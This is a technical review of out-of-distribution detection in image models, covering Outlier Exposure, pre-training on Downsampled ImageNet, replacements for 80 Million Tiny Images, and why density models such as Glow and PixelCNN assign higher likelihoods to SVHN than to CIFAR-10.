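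They also give a theoretical argument for training on more kinds of outlier. The detectors that separate the ID images from the training outliers as well as possible may behave very differently on other images, and training could produce any one of them. Adding new kinds of outlier can rule out some of these detectors but cannot add any, so the worst detector left is no worse than the worst one before.

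This argument lowers only an upper bound on the error, so the error itself may not fall. It also requires every training outlier to be OOD, which isn't true when a CIFAR-10 network trains on unfiltered ImageNet images.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to the outliers that were difficult for the network. This improved its results on the hardest test images but made it slightly worse at detecting noise.

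### Pre-training on Downsampled ImageNet

In 2018, He, Girshick and Dollár argued that pre-training on ImageNet mostly saves time, because a network trained from scratch reaches the same accuracy if it trains for long enough. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, accepted this for ordinary accuracy but tested whether pre-training had other benefits, including for OOD detection.

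They trained a Wide ResNet 40-2 to classify the 1,000 classes of Downsampled ImageNet at 32×32 pixels. After 100 epochs, they trained the whole network on CIFAR for ten more. For comparison, they trained another network only on CIFAR, for 100 epochs. They tested both with MSP on the eight test sets from Outlier Exposure and averaged the results over five runs.

This procedure uses the ImageNet pictures as ordinary labelled examples. Unlike Outlier Exposure, it doesn't train the network to be uncertain about any images, so any improvement in detection is a by-product of better features. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two networks had different learning rates and only the one trained from scratch used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

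Mean AUROC rose from 91.5% to 94.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.4% to 83.1% on CIFAR-100. The second gain looks far more impressive, but the individual results change the picture:

| OOD test set | CIFAR-10 network, AUROC | CIFAR-100 network, AUROC | Change for CIFAR-100, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 96.2 → 96.7 | 48.8 → 96.5 | +47.7 |
| Rademacher noise | 97.5 → 97.6 | 52.3 → 98.8 | +46.5 |
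| Blobs | 94.7 → 97.2 | 85.9 → 89.6 | +3.7 |
| Textures | 88.3 → 93.7 | 73.5 → 79.7 | +6.2 |
| SVHN | 91.8 → 95.7 | 74.5 → 79.6 | +5.1 |
| Places365 | 87.4 → 91.0 | 74.1 → 74.6 | +0.5 |
| LSUN | 88.7 → 93.7 | 70.5 → 70.9 | +0.4 |
| The other CIFAR set | 87.1 → 90.7 | 75.5 → 75.3 | −0.2 |
| Mean | 91.5 → 94.5 | 69.4 → 83.1 | +13.7 |

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika don't break down the average. The eight changes for CIFAR-100 sum to 109.9 points, and the two kinds of noise contribute 94.2 of them, or about 86%. The mean over the other six sets rises from 75.7% to 78.3%, a gain of 2.6 points, compared with 13.7 over all eight.

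The network trained from scratch performed at about chance level on noise, and pre-training fixed this. The improvement is real but narrow, since pre-training made almost no difference on scenes or CIFAR-10. The from-scratch baseline is also unstable, since the same design scored 64.7% on Gaussian noise in the Outlier Exposure experiments.

With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, most of the gain comes from photographs instead. The network trained from scratch already detected noise well, so noise accounts for only 0.6 of the 24.6 points gained in total over the eight sets. The five photographic sets improved by 4.3 points on average. Pre-training can therefore help with photographs, and the CIFAR-10 result is better evidence of this even though its overall gain is smaller.

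The third ID dataset was Tiny ImageNet. For this experiment, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika used the 64×64 version of Downsampled ImageNet and removed Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes from it. Mean AUROC rose from 71.8% to 73.9%, but the entire rise came from the Gaussian noise test set. On the other seven sets, the average fell from 75.0% to 74.8%.

The noise sets also inflate the average gain from Outlier Exposure, but much less than the gain from pre-training. For the CIFAR-100 network, the two noise sets accounted for about 38% of the total AUROC gain, and every photographic set except CIFAR-10 improved by at least 11 points. Pre-training and Outlier Exposure raised the mean AUROC for CIFAR-100 by similar amounts, but only Outlier Exposure substantially improved the detection of photographs.

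### Replacing 80 Million Tiny Images

80 Million Tiny Images, the outlier collection behind these results, is no longer available. Prabhu and Birhane (2020) reported in *Large Image Datasets* that its labels included racist slurs and other offensive terms. The terms came from WordNet, which supplied the search words. The dataset's creators withdrew it in mid-2020 and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. They decided against cleaning it by hand because there were too many images and people often can't tell what a 32×32-pixel picture shows. The two CIFAR datasets remained in use.

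The closest replacement is 300K Random Images, the filtered subset that Hendrycks and his co-authors offer on their code page. *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Lei, Ji and Liu, 2025) uses it explicitly because of the withdrawal. Because the images come from the withdrawn collection, the subset doesn't fully avoid the original problem.

In *ATOM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) built an alternative called ImageNet-RC (for "random crop") from Downsampled ImageNet. They added a four-pixel border to each of the 1.28 million 64×64 training images, then cut a random 32×32 patch from it.

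The table compares the results of plain Outlier Exposure using each source of outliers. Here FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector misses, averaged over six test sets, whereas the original experiments reported the false-alarm rate.

| Training outliers | Study | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 Million Tiny Images | Chen and colleagues | 3.7 | 49.2 |
| 300K Random Images | Lei and colleagues | 4.3 | 46.5 |
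| 300K Random Images | Jiang and colleagues | | 47.1 |
| ImageNet-RC | Chen and colleagues | 9.7 | 18.5 |
| ImageNet-RC | Yao and colleagues | 9.7 | 19.5 |
| ImageNet-RC | Jiang and colleagues | | 10.0 |

The figures from *DOS* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) are for CIFAR-100 only. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment once, but the other studies found a similar pattern.

Using 300,000 images instead of the full collection made little difference. Switching to ImageNet-RC more than doubled the miss rate on CIFAR-10 but reduced it by well over half on CIFAR-100, so no single source of outliers is best for both datasets.

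The effect on CIFAR-100 is bigger than most differences between methods. Jiang and colleagues propose grouping outliers into clusters and training on the most difficult image from each. With 300K Random Images, their method missed 24.4% of OOD images, about half as many as plain Outlier Exposure. But plain Outlier Exposure with ImageNet-RC missed only 10.0%. When two papers use different outliers, the difference in their results may therefore be due more to the outliers than to the methods.

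Size can't explain the advantage of ImageNet-RC, since 80 Million Tiny Images is about 60 times larger. A more plausible explanation is that patches of ImageNet photographs look different from CIFAR pictures. A network that learns this difference could use it on the test sets, which also come from other sources. Tiny Images shares a source with CIFAR, so a network has to separate the two by content. In Jiang and colleagues' results, ImageNet-RC cut the miss rate from 45.7% to 0.0% on the shrunken LSUN images and from 48.6% to 0.0% on iSUN. On Places365, the rate only fell from 54.7% to 30.9%, although all three sets show scenes. Testing a CIFAR-100 network on CIFAR-10 would help to settle the question, because the two sets look alike, but this test isn't part of the usual six.

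Chen and colleagues also found that the gains disappear on OOD images altered to fool the detector. They changed each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-10, trained with Tiny Images, then missed 99.9% of OOD images, up from 3.7%.

A second test needed no access to the network's internals. The researchers made 75 versions of each image with effects such as blur, noise and fog, and kept the one that the detector scored as most like in-distribution data. The miss rate was 56.3%. This is still a worst case, since a real camera produces one version of a scene, not the most misleading of 75.

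Their method, ATOM, trains on outliers altered in this adversarial way. In each epoch, it scores 400,000 candidate outliers with the current network and trains on 100,000 of the harder ones, skipping the hardest eighth for CIFAR-10 and the hardest half for CIFAR-100. ATOM missed 1.7% of unaltered images, 20.6% under the pixel attack and 25.3% under the second test.

### When the extra images overlap with the test

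Extra training images can overlap with a test in two ways, with opposite effects on the score. If they include ID classes, the network learns to give low confidence to images it should recognise, which makes detection worse. If they include the test's OOD classes, the network has already trained on the classes it is supposed to detect as unfamiliar, which inflates the score.

Lei and colleagues measured the first effect directly. They trained a network on half of CIFAR-10 and mixed images from the other half into a set of CIFAR-100 outliers. They used Outlier Exposure as the detector, with the largest logit as its score instead of MSP.

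| Share of CIFAR-10 images among the outliers | FPR95 (OOD images missed) | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.0 | 92.2 |
| 5% | 22.1 | 91.3 |
| 10% | 25.5 | 90.9 |
| 30% | 37.7 | 89.0 |

Without outliers, the same score missed 47.4%, so even badly contaminated outliers were better than none. But 10% contamination removed about a quarter of the benefit.

Contamination at this level is realistic. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika used the WordNet hierarchy to list 153 classes of Downsampled ImageNet, 15% of the total, that are related to CIFAR-10. Most are breeds of dog. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the overlap for ImageNet-RC but argue that a random patch will usually not contain the object. They give no count to support this, and part of a dog can still be recognisable as a dog. Contamination may be one reason why ImageNet-RC did worse than Tiny Images on CIFAR-10, though none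 of these studies isolated its effect.

For pre-training, the worry is slightly different. A network that has already learned to recognise 100 or more breeds of dog has a head start on CIFAR-10's dog class, and its confidence on ID images may be higher for that reason. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika therefore repeated some experiments without the 153 classes:

- **Adversarial attacks:** accuracy on images altered to fool the classifier was 1.04 points lower than with all 1,000 classes.
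- **Wrong training labels:** a summary of the error rate across levels of label corruption was 14.5%, against 15.9% with all classes and 28.7% without pre-training. Removing the classes did no harm here.
- **Unequal class sizes:** the error rate rose by 2.1 points, small next to the 12.6-point advantage that pre-training had over SMOTE, a standard remedy that creates artificial examples of rare classes.

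These results are reassuring for the three tasks, but they don't cover OOD detection. The closest evidence is the Tiny ImageNet experiment, which did remove the ID classes and showed no average gain outside Gaussian noise. Tiny ImageNet is a harder dataset with larger images, so this result leaves open whether the CIFAR-10 gain came from related classes.

Overlap with the OOD classes did not guarantee a better score either. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika pre-trained their CIFAR-100 network on data that included all 153 related classes, and it still got no better at detecting CIFAR-10. The same applies to Outlier Exposure with Tiny Images, where Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images themselves but not other pictures of the same classes.

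Overlap matters more when Tiny ImageNet is the OOD set, so Zhang and colleagues built TIN-597 as a separate source of outliers. The six natural-image sets contain no Tiny ImageNet images, so overlap with Tiny ImageNet does not affect the ImageNet-RC results above.

### Large pre-trained models and what counts as unseen

Much larger models did well on the test where both methods had done poorly. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) used Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The models were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes, and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images rose from a previous best of 85% to more than 96%, and reached 98.7% with one image from each CIFAR-10 class as an example outlier.

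Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika had earlier reached 75.3% on the same test after pre-training on Downsampled ImageNet. The newer experiment used a different type of network, far more classes and larger images, so it is unclear which change caused the difference in results.

Whether CIFAR-10 was still "unseen" depends on the definition, because ImageNet-21k includes many kinds of dog, ship and truck. On one view, this doesn't matter because a ship is not among CIFAR-100's classes, so the detector should flag it, and a developer may use any knowledge that helps. Zhang and colleagues' definition of OOD fits this view, since it compares a picture with the ID source and not with all the data the network was trained on.

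On the other view, the test is supposed to represent inputs the model was not prepared for. CIFAR-10 classes are then a poor substitute, because the model learned about them in advance. The problem is worse for the few-shot result of 98.7%, which uses examples of the OOD classes.

Both views are reasonable. The 96% figure is strong evidence that a model with broad visual knowledge can tell closely related classes apart, but much weaker evidence about how it would handle objects missing from its pre-training data, such as a new kind of machine or an unknown disease.

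### Newer methods, including results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly kept Outlier Exposure's basic method and changed either the outliers or the loss. Yao and colleagues create new outliers by blending pairs of existing ones pixel by pixel, giving more weight to the image that is less familiar to the network. With ImageNet-RC as the source of outliers, plain Outlier Exposure had an FPR95 of 9.7% on CIFAR-10 and 19.5% on CIFAR-100, and their method reduced these to 1.9% and 8.5%.

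A larger benchmark used 200 ImageNet classes as ID data and the other 800 as training outliers. Plain Outlier Exposure reduced the miss rate on near-OOD sets from 70.4% with MSP to 59.1%, but on far-OOD sets it stayed at about 55%. This is nearly the opposite of the pattern for CIFAR-100 networks, where detection improved on noise and textures but not on the most similar set. The ImageNet outliers closely resembled the ID data, so the network probably learned fine distinctions between objects but little about unusual textures.

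Lei and colleagues changed the loss. They point out that an outlier can share features with an ID class, as when a car's headlights look like a cat's eyes. Forcing all classes to equal probability trains the network to ignore such features. Their loss instead caps the target probability for each class at a small value and leaves probabilities below the cap roughly unchanged.

With 300K Random Images, the method reduced the miss rate from 4.3% to 3.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 46.5% to 43.0% on CIFAR-100. The advantage was much larger when the outliers were contaminated. At 30% contamination, the method had a miss rate of 20.7%, compared with 37.7% for Outlier Exposure using the same score.

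Their comparison also includes a result that weakens the case for training with outliers. On CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from the average for each class, had a miss rate of 46.4% without any outliers in training. Plain Outlier Exposure had the same miss rate, though a somewhat higher AUROC (89.8% against 87.4%). On CIFAR-10, outliers clearly helped, with a miss rate of 4.3% against 24.0% without them.

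The 2026 method of Shen and colleagues, RecOE, works on internal features too. For each image, the network produces a long list of numbers just before its final layer. RecOE learns two small sets of directions that summarise these lists, one for ID images and one for outliers. It then tries to rebuild each new image's features from each set. The score is:

S(x) = (error with the outlier directions) − (error with the ID directions)

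An ID image should be easy to rebuild from the ID directions and hard to rebuild from the outlier directions, so a low score marks an image as OOD. The network and both sets of directions train together, and an extra loss term penalises ID images that fit the outlier directions and outlier images that fit the ID directions. Without this term, the miss rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 4.4% to 29.2%.

Plain Outlier Exposure missed 13.8% in the same experiment, and MSP without outliers missed 52.2%. All three figures are averages over texture and scene images, so they don't measure detection in the hard case of new objects in CIFAR-like pictures. The training outliers came from Tiny ImageNet, so some of them probably show CIFAR-10 classes.

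On full-size ImageNet, RecOE missed 36.3% of OOD images, compared with 61.9% for plain Outlier Exposure. Mahalanobis++, a newer version of the distance-based detector, missed 49.5% without using any outliers. Shen and colleagues also tried a stricter set-up in which 100 ImageNet classes were ID and 800 others served as outliers, so that both came from the same source. There, RecOE had a better miss rate than Outlier Exposure (63.6% against 69.2%) but a worse AUROC (80.8% against 85.8%).

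## Likelihood experiments on CIFAR-10, SVHN and small ImageNet images

Most of the detectors described so far start from a classifier, which needs labelled images. A density model learns without labels how probable different images are under the distribution of the training data, so an unfamiliar image should get a low probability. Christopher Bishop proposed detecting novel inputs this way in 1994, before density models were good enough to try it on photographs.

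In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested using likelihood to detect out-of-distribution images with modern models and found that it can fail badly. Models trained on CIFAR-10 gave SVHN's house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10's own images.

### Density models and bits per dimension

Nalisnick and colleagues tested three kinds of density model. All of them learn by making the training images as probable as possible.

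- **Flows** use an invertible function f to turn an image into a list of numbers of the same length. Training pushes these numbers to look like draws from a normal distribution. The flow in most of the experiments is called Glow.
- **PixelCNN** predicts an image one value at a time from the values before it. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole image.
- **Variational autoencoders** squeeze an image into a short code and rebuild it. Their likelihoods are approximate, while those of the other two are exact.

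The usual unit is bits per dimension:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D

D is the number of values in the image (3,072 for CIFAR-10). We can read the result as a compressed file size, because a good density model is also a good compressor. A model that treats all 256 brightness levels as equally likely needs 8 bits per dimension. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so an OOD image should need more bits than an ID image.

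### Higher likelihoods for unfamiliar images

Glow trained on CIFAR-10 needed 3.46 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 test images and only 2.39 for SVHN. It therefore gave SVHN images a higher likelihood, by about 3,300 bits per image, although they came from outside its training distribution. The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods was shifted upwards, so a few odd images can't explain the gap. The gap was present throughout training, and averaging five separately trained models left it almost unchanged. PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder gave the same result.

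In the same experiments, a Glow trained on SVHN needed 2.06 bits per dimension for SVHN test images, about 0.33 fewer than the Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 model was therefore less efficient on the unfamiliar images, but house numbers are so much easier to compress than CIFAR-10 photographs that it still needed far fewer bits for them.

This also fits the result with the datasets swapped. Glow trained on SVHN correctly gave CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood than SVHN, because the CIFAR-10 images were both unfamiliar and harder to compress. A detector can therefore look excellent or useless on the same two datasets, depending on which one it was trained on.

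Glow trained on ImageNet assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than to ImageNet test images. The difference was drastic for SVHN and modest for the two CIFAR sets. SVHN is the clearer failure because ImageNet contains many of the same kinds of objects as CIFAR-10.

Nalisnick and colleagues call this dataset "ImageNet" and describe its images as 32×32 pixels. They cite neither of the papers that introduced a Downsampled ImageNet. They more likely used the 2016 release for generative models, but they could also have used the 2017 release.

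### The variance argument

For a flow, the log-likelihood has two parts:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first part measures how likely the transformed numbers are under the normal distribution. The second, the volume term, measures how much f stretches the space around the image. In Glow, SVHN scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 on the first part and much higher on the second, so the volume term seemed the likely cause of SVHN's higher likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues then built a constant-volume Glow, in which the second part is the same for every image, and SVHN still got a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10.

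They explained this result by approximating log p with a second-order expansion around a point x₀, the mean image. If the two datasets have the same mean, the gap between their average log-likelihoods is:

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr( ∇² log p(x₀) × (Σ_q − Σ_p*) )

- **E_q and E_p\*** are averages over the OOD data and the training data.
- **∇² log p(x₀)** is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the log-likelihood curves at the mean image.
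- **Σ_q and Σ_p\*** are the covariance matrices of the two datasets, with the variance of each pixel value on the diagonal.
- **Tr** adds up the diagonal entries of the product.

A positive result means that the OOD data gets the higher likelihood. For a constant-volume Glow with normally distributed outputs, the expression simplifies to a sum over the three colour channels:

gap ≈ −(1 / 2σ²) × Σ_c α_c² × (V_c,OOD − V_c,train)

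Here σ² is the variance of the normal distribution, α_c depends on the network's learned weights, and V_c is the variance in channel c, summed over all pixel positions. The three values of V_c are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. SVHN's variance is lower in every channel and α_c² can't be negative, so the predicted likelihood is higher for SVHN whatever weights the network learns.

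Informally, the log-likelihood is highest near the average image and decreases with distance from it. SVHN has roughly the same average as CIFAR-10 but less spread, so its images lie closer to the peak.

The argument needs several assumptions:

1. The expansion holds for real images, although it is accurate only close to x₀. Nalisnick and colleagues call it crude.
2. The means are equal. In fact they differ by up to 38 brightness levels out of 256 at some positions.
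3. The covariance matrices are diagonal, so neighbouring pixels are uncorrelated. This is plainly false for photographs.
4. The flow has constant volume, which ordinary Glow does not.

Even so, the formula made some correct predictions. ImageNet has the highest variance of these datasets and SVHN the lowest, and their likelihoods under the ImageNet model fall in the reverse order, as predicted. Moving pixel values towards mid-grey reduces the variance, and this raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images.

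Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, tested the explanation more directly by adding a tiny amount of Gaussian noise to SVHN images. The noise raised the average pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. The formula therefore predicts almost no change in likelihood, but the likelihoods of the noisy SVHN images fell below those of CIFAR-10.

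Lu and colleagues give the variance of the noise as 0.0064, but the change they report fits a standard deviation of 0.0064, or less than two brightness levels. Noise of that size adds roughly 2.7 unpredictable bits per dimension, more than Glow's total for SVHN images in the 2018 experiments. This suggests that SVHN's likelihood advantage came mostly from its smoothness, which the formula leaves out because it treats neighbouring pixels as uncorrelated. The test used an ordinary Glow, so it doesn't refute the result for constant-volume flows, but it rules out variance as the general explanation.

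### PixelCNN++ with and without Outlier Exposure

In the Outlier Exposure paper, Hendrycks and colleagues found the same failure independently. They trained PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, on CIFAR-10 and used its bits per pixel as the anomaly score. They then fine-tuned it for two epochs on pairs of ID images and outliers with this loss:

max(0, number of pixels + nll(ID image) − nll(outlier))

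The negative log-likelihood (nll) is high for improbable images. The loss is zero when the outlier's nll exceeds the in-distribution image's by at least one unit per pixel, so training widens the gap until it reaches that margin.

| OOD test set | AUROC before → after | FPR95 before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100.0 → 100.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Rademacher noise | 44.2 → 56.5 | 61.4 → 50.3 |
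| Blobs | 93.2 → 99.5 | 17.2 → 1.3 |
| Textures | 69.4 → 88.8 | 96.8 → 48.9 |
| SVHN | 15.8 → 75.8 | 98.8 → 86.9 |
| Places365 | 74.8 → 89.3 | 86.1 → 50.3 |
| LSUN | 76.4 → 90.9 | 76.9 → 43.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.4 → 68.5 | 96.1 → 89.8 |
| Mean | 65.8 → 83.7 | 66.6 → 46.4 |

An AUROC of 15.8% on SVHN is much worse than guessing. It means that when an SVHN image was paired with a CIFAR-10 image, the SVHN image got the higher likelihood 84% of the time. Outlier Exposure raised the AUROC to 75.8%, but the detector would still be of little use in practice because its FPR95 was 87%, so catching 95% of SVHN images would mean also flagging 87% of CIFAR-10 images. Plain MSP had an AUROC of 91.8% on the same two datasets.

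The model detected Gaussian noise perfectly but did worse than chance on Rademacher noise, so good detection of one kind of noise is weak evidence that a model will detect another.

### High density and low probability

Another explanation is that likelihood was the wrong thing to measure. In many dimensions, the points with the highest density can be points that the model almost never produces. For example, a normal distribution with 3,072 independent values, each with mean 0 and variance 1, has its highest density where every value is 0. Yet nearly all samples lie about 55 units from that point (the square root of 3,072), because there is far more volume at that distance. Statisticians call the region where nearly all samples fall the typical set.

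Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that SVHN images have high density but lie outside the typical set. This would explain why a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything that looks like a house number. Their test takes a batch of M images and flags it if the average likelihood is unusual in either direction:

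| (1/M) × Σ −log p(x_m) − H | > ε

H is the expected value of −log p(x), estimated from the training images. The threshold ε comes from repeatedly drawing batches of held-out ID images. The table gives the share of batches that the test flagged when run with Glow.

| Trained on | Tested on | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
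| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

False alarms were at most 2%. These are good results for batches, but the test requires all the images in a batch to come from the same source, and a deployed classifier usually has to judge images one by one. The test also detected only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches when the model was trained on CIFAR-10, even with 150 images per batch.

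An ordinary t-test on the average likelihoods did about as well (for example, 44% on SVHN pairs). The experiment therefore shows that looking for unusually high likelihoods helps, but it isn't strong evidence for the theory of typical sets. Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath disputed that theory in 2021 and blamed errors in the models' density estimates instead.

Kamkari and colleagues developed a related idea in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024), using the local intrinsic dimension around an image, which is roughly the number of independent ways it can vary under the model. Simple images have a low intrinsic dimension, and the density around them can be very high even though the region is so thin that it contains almost no probability. Their detector uses one threshold for likelihood and another for intrinsic dimension, so an image with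 a high likelihood can still count as OOD if its intrinsic dimension is low.

This method clearly outperformed likelihood alone, which supports the geometric account. One weakness is that different estimators of intrinsic dimension give very different values for the same image datasets. Kamkari and colleagues suggest that their detector works anyway because it needs only the ranking of the estimates.

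### Subtracting what any image would cost

Other remedies compare the model's likelihood with that of a second model. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) first trained a model on DNA sequences from known bacteria. Its likelihood barely separated these from sequences from new bacteria, with an AUROC of 62.6%. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, a general property that does little to identify the bacterium.

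They suspected that image backgrounds have the same effect. Their score is:

LLR(x) = log p_θ(x) − log p_θ₀(x)

The first model, p_θ, trains on normal data. The second, p_θ₀, trains on data with typically 10 to 20% of the values replaced by random ones, which destroys the objects but preserves the general statistics. If both models capture the background equally well, its contribution cancels out of their likelihood ratio, and a low ratio marks an image as OOD.

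The method significantly outperformed plain likelihood on images, including CIFAR-10 against SVHN, one of the two dataset pairs tested. But it needs a second model and a suitable amount of noise. Ren and colleagues chose the amount for this pair using greyscale CIFAR-10 images as stand-in outliers.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, used an ordinary image compressor as the second model:

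S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Both terms are in bits per dimension, and L(x) is the size of the compressed file. A high score means the density model needs many bits compared with a general-purpose compressor.

"Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models" gives strong evidence that an image's complexity affects its likelihood. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between likelihood and compressed size across datasets was below −0.9. When images of random noise were averaged over larger and larger blocks, which makes them progressively simpler, the likelihood rose at each step.

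| OOD test set | Glow, AUROC | PixelCNN++, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8.3 → 95.0 | 8.3 → 92.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2 → 73.6 | 52.6 → 53.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3 → 71.6 | 64.2 → 58.9 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 56.4 → 61.8 | 50.6 → 51.4 |

The correction greatly improved the result on SVHN but helped much less with photographs of objects. Serrà and colleagues compared each test set with CIFAR-10's training images instead of its test images, so even CIFAR-10's own test images scored 61.8% with Glow (last row). Part of the 73.6% on CIFAR-100 probably reflects the difference between training images and new ones.

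### Does the fault lie in flows?

In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson attributed the failure to the design of the networks. They found that flows reach high likelihoods by learning generic graphical features and correlations between nearby pixels, which most photographs share. A flow can therefore assign accurate probabilities to pixels without learning what objects such as horses look like.

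This is convincing for flows, but PixelCNN and variational autoencoders have different designs and show the same failure. Lu and colleagues used several types of network to rank CIFAR-10 test images by likelihood. Smooth, simple images ranked as most likely and busy ones as least likely with Glow, PixelCNN++, iGPT (which predicts pixels in sequence), a diffusion model and I-JEPA, which was not designed to estimate density. DINOv2, which was also not designed for this, was an exception on enlarged CIFAR-10 images.

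They also retrained three of the models on only the least likely tenth of the training set, which contained the most complex images. The new rankings had correlations of 0.80 to 1.00 with the originals. When they trained on a single complex image, the correlation was at least 0.94 for iGPT and 0.84 for Glow, but only 0.13 for PixelCNN++. The higher likelihoods for simple images therefore can't come just from simple images in the training data.

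Before training, Glow's ranking already had a correlation of 0.48 with its final ranking, while the correlations for iGPT and PixelCNN++ were close to zero. Flows therefore seem to have a bias built into their design, but other networks acquire one during training. Lu and colleagues don't claim to know why.

### Diffusion models and other recent work

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, produce much more realistic pictures than the models of 2018, but their likelihoods fail in the same way. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025), a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 still gave SVHN images a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. Modelling the internal features of a CIFAR-10 classifier instead of raw pixels made the likelihood more useful, but this again requires a trained classifier.

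*Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) also found higher likelihoods for SVHN with a diffusion-based method. The effect disappeared after the researchers perturbed the labels, and the separation improved when they also kept only the CIFAR-10 images that the classifier labeled correctly. This filtering makes the test easier than real use, where a system can't check true labels to remove difficult ID images.

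Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better density models won't solve the problem. A detector should estimate the probability that x is OOD, which depends on the ratio p(x|OOD) / p(x), and knowing p(x) doesn't give the numerator. Density also depends on the measurement scale. Recording brightness on a logarithmic scale could change which image has the highest density, even though the images would be the same.

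The paper gives an example in which each data point is a single number. ID values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD values from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect density model of the ID data treats values far from 0 in either direction as anomalous and gets an AUROC of about 86%. A model that wrongly places the mean far below 0 gets 92%, because it ranks larger numbers as more anomalous and OOD values tend to be larger.

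In their experiments with flows trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, models with better likelihoods were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10. Detection is still possible under this argument, but every method needs some assumption about what OOD images are like. Serrà and colleagues' compressor and Ren and colleagues' background model can both be seen as stand-ins for the missing p(x|OOD).

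Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, detect out-of-distribution images without using likelihood. They train a flow-matching model, which turns noise into images through a smooth, reversible process, and run it backwards on each test image. An ID image should turn into 3,072 numbers that look like independent draws from a normal distribution. Their method, SITN, checks whether the numbers follow that distribution and whether they contain regular patterns, then uses the more unusual result.

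They also tested earlier remedies on the same model, scoring one image at a time. DoSE checks whether several of the model's statistics take their usual values. WAIC trains five models and lowers an image's score if they disagree about its likelihood. The figures are AUROC in percent.

| Trained on → tested on | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | Complexity | WAIC | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
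| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 10.5 | 79.0 | 80.2 | 78.2 | 33.2 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 49.6 | 42.1 | 43.2 | 61.5 | 45.0 | 67.1 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 95.4 | 98.4 | 72.9 | 74.5 | 98.6 |
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 72.8 | 68.8 | 71.7 | 22.4 | 60.9 | 91.0 |
| CelebA → SVHN | 17.9 | 65.6 | 77.6 | 7.7 | 44.9 | 98.6 |

The complexity correction fixed the original failure but made detection much worse on both test sets when the model was trained on faces. WAIC did poorly throughout, and Nalisnick and colleagues had also failed to reproduce its published success on SVHN. SITN was the best method on every pair here, though its 67.1% for faces against CIFAR-10 is still weak.

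### What a good score on SVHN can prove

The SVHN pair was very useful for exposing the failure because one clear counterexample is enough to show that a high likelihood doesn't make an image familiar. The problem extends well beyond photographs. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a density model of brain recordings gave higher likelihoods to artificially smoothed signals than to real ones. It also gave high likelihoods to recordings with completely flat channels. In a hospital, a flat channel could be caused by a loose electrode, which a detector should catch.

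Success on the pair is much weaker evidence, because a detector can also succeed with the trivial rule of flagging images with a high likelihood instead of a low one. This reverses every comparison, so an AUROC of 10.5% becomes 89.5%. On Bomatter and colleagues' model, the reversed score beats typicality, DoSE and the complexity correction on SVHN. With PixelCNN++, it would reach 84.2%, compared with 75.8% for Outlier Exposure. But it would score 0% on Gaussian noise and only 47.6% on CIFAR-100.

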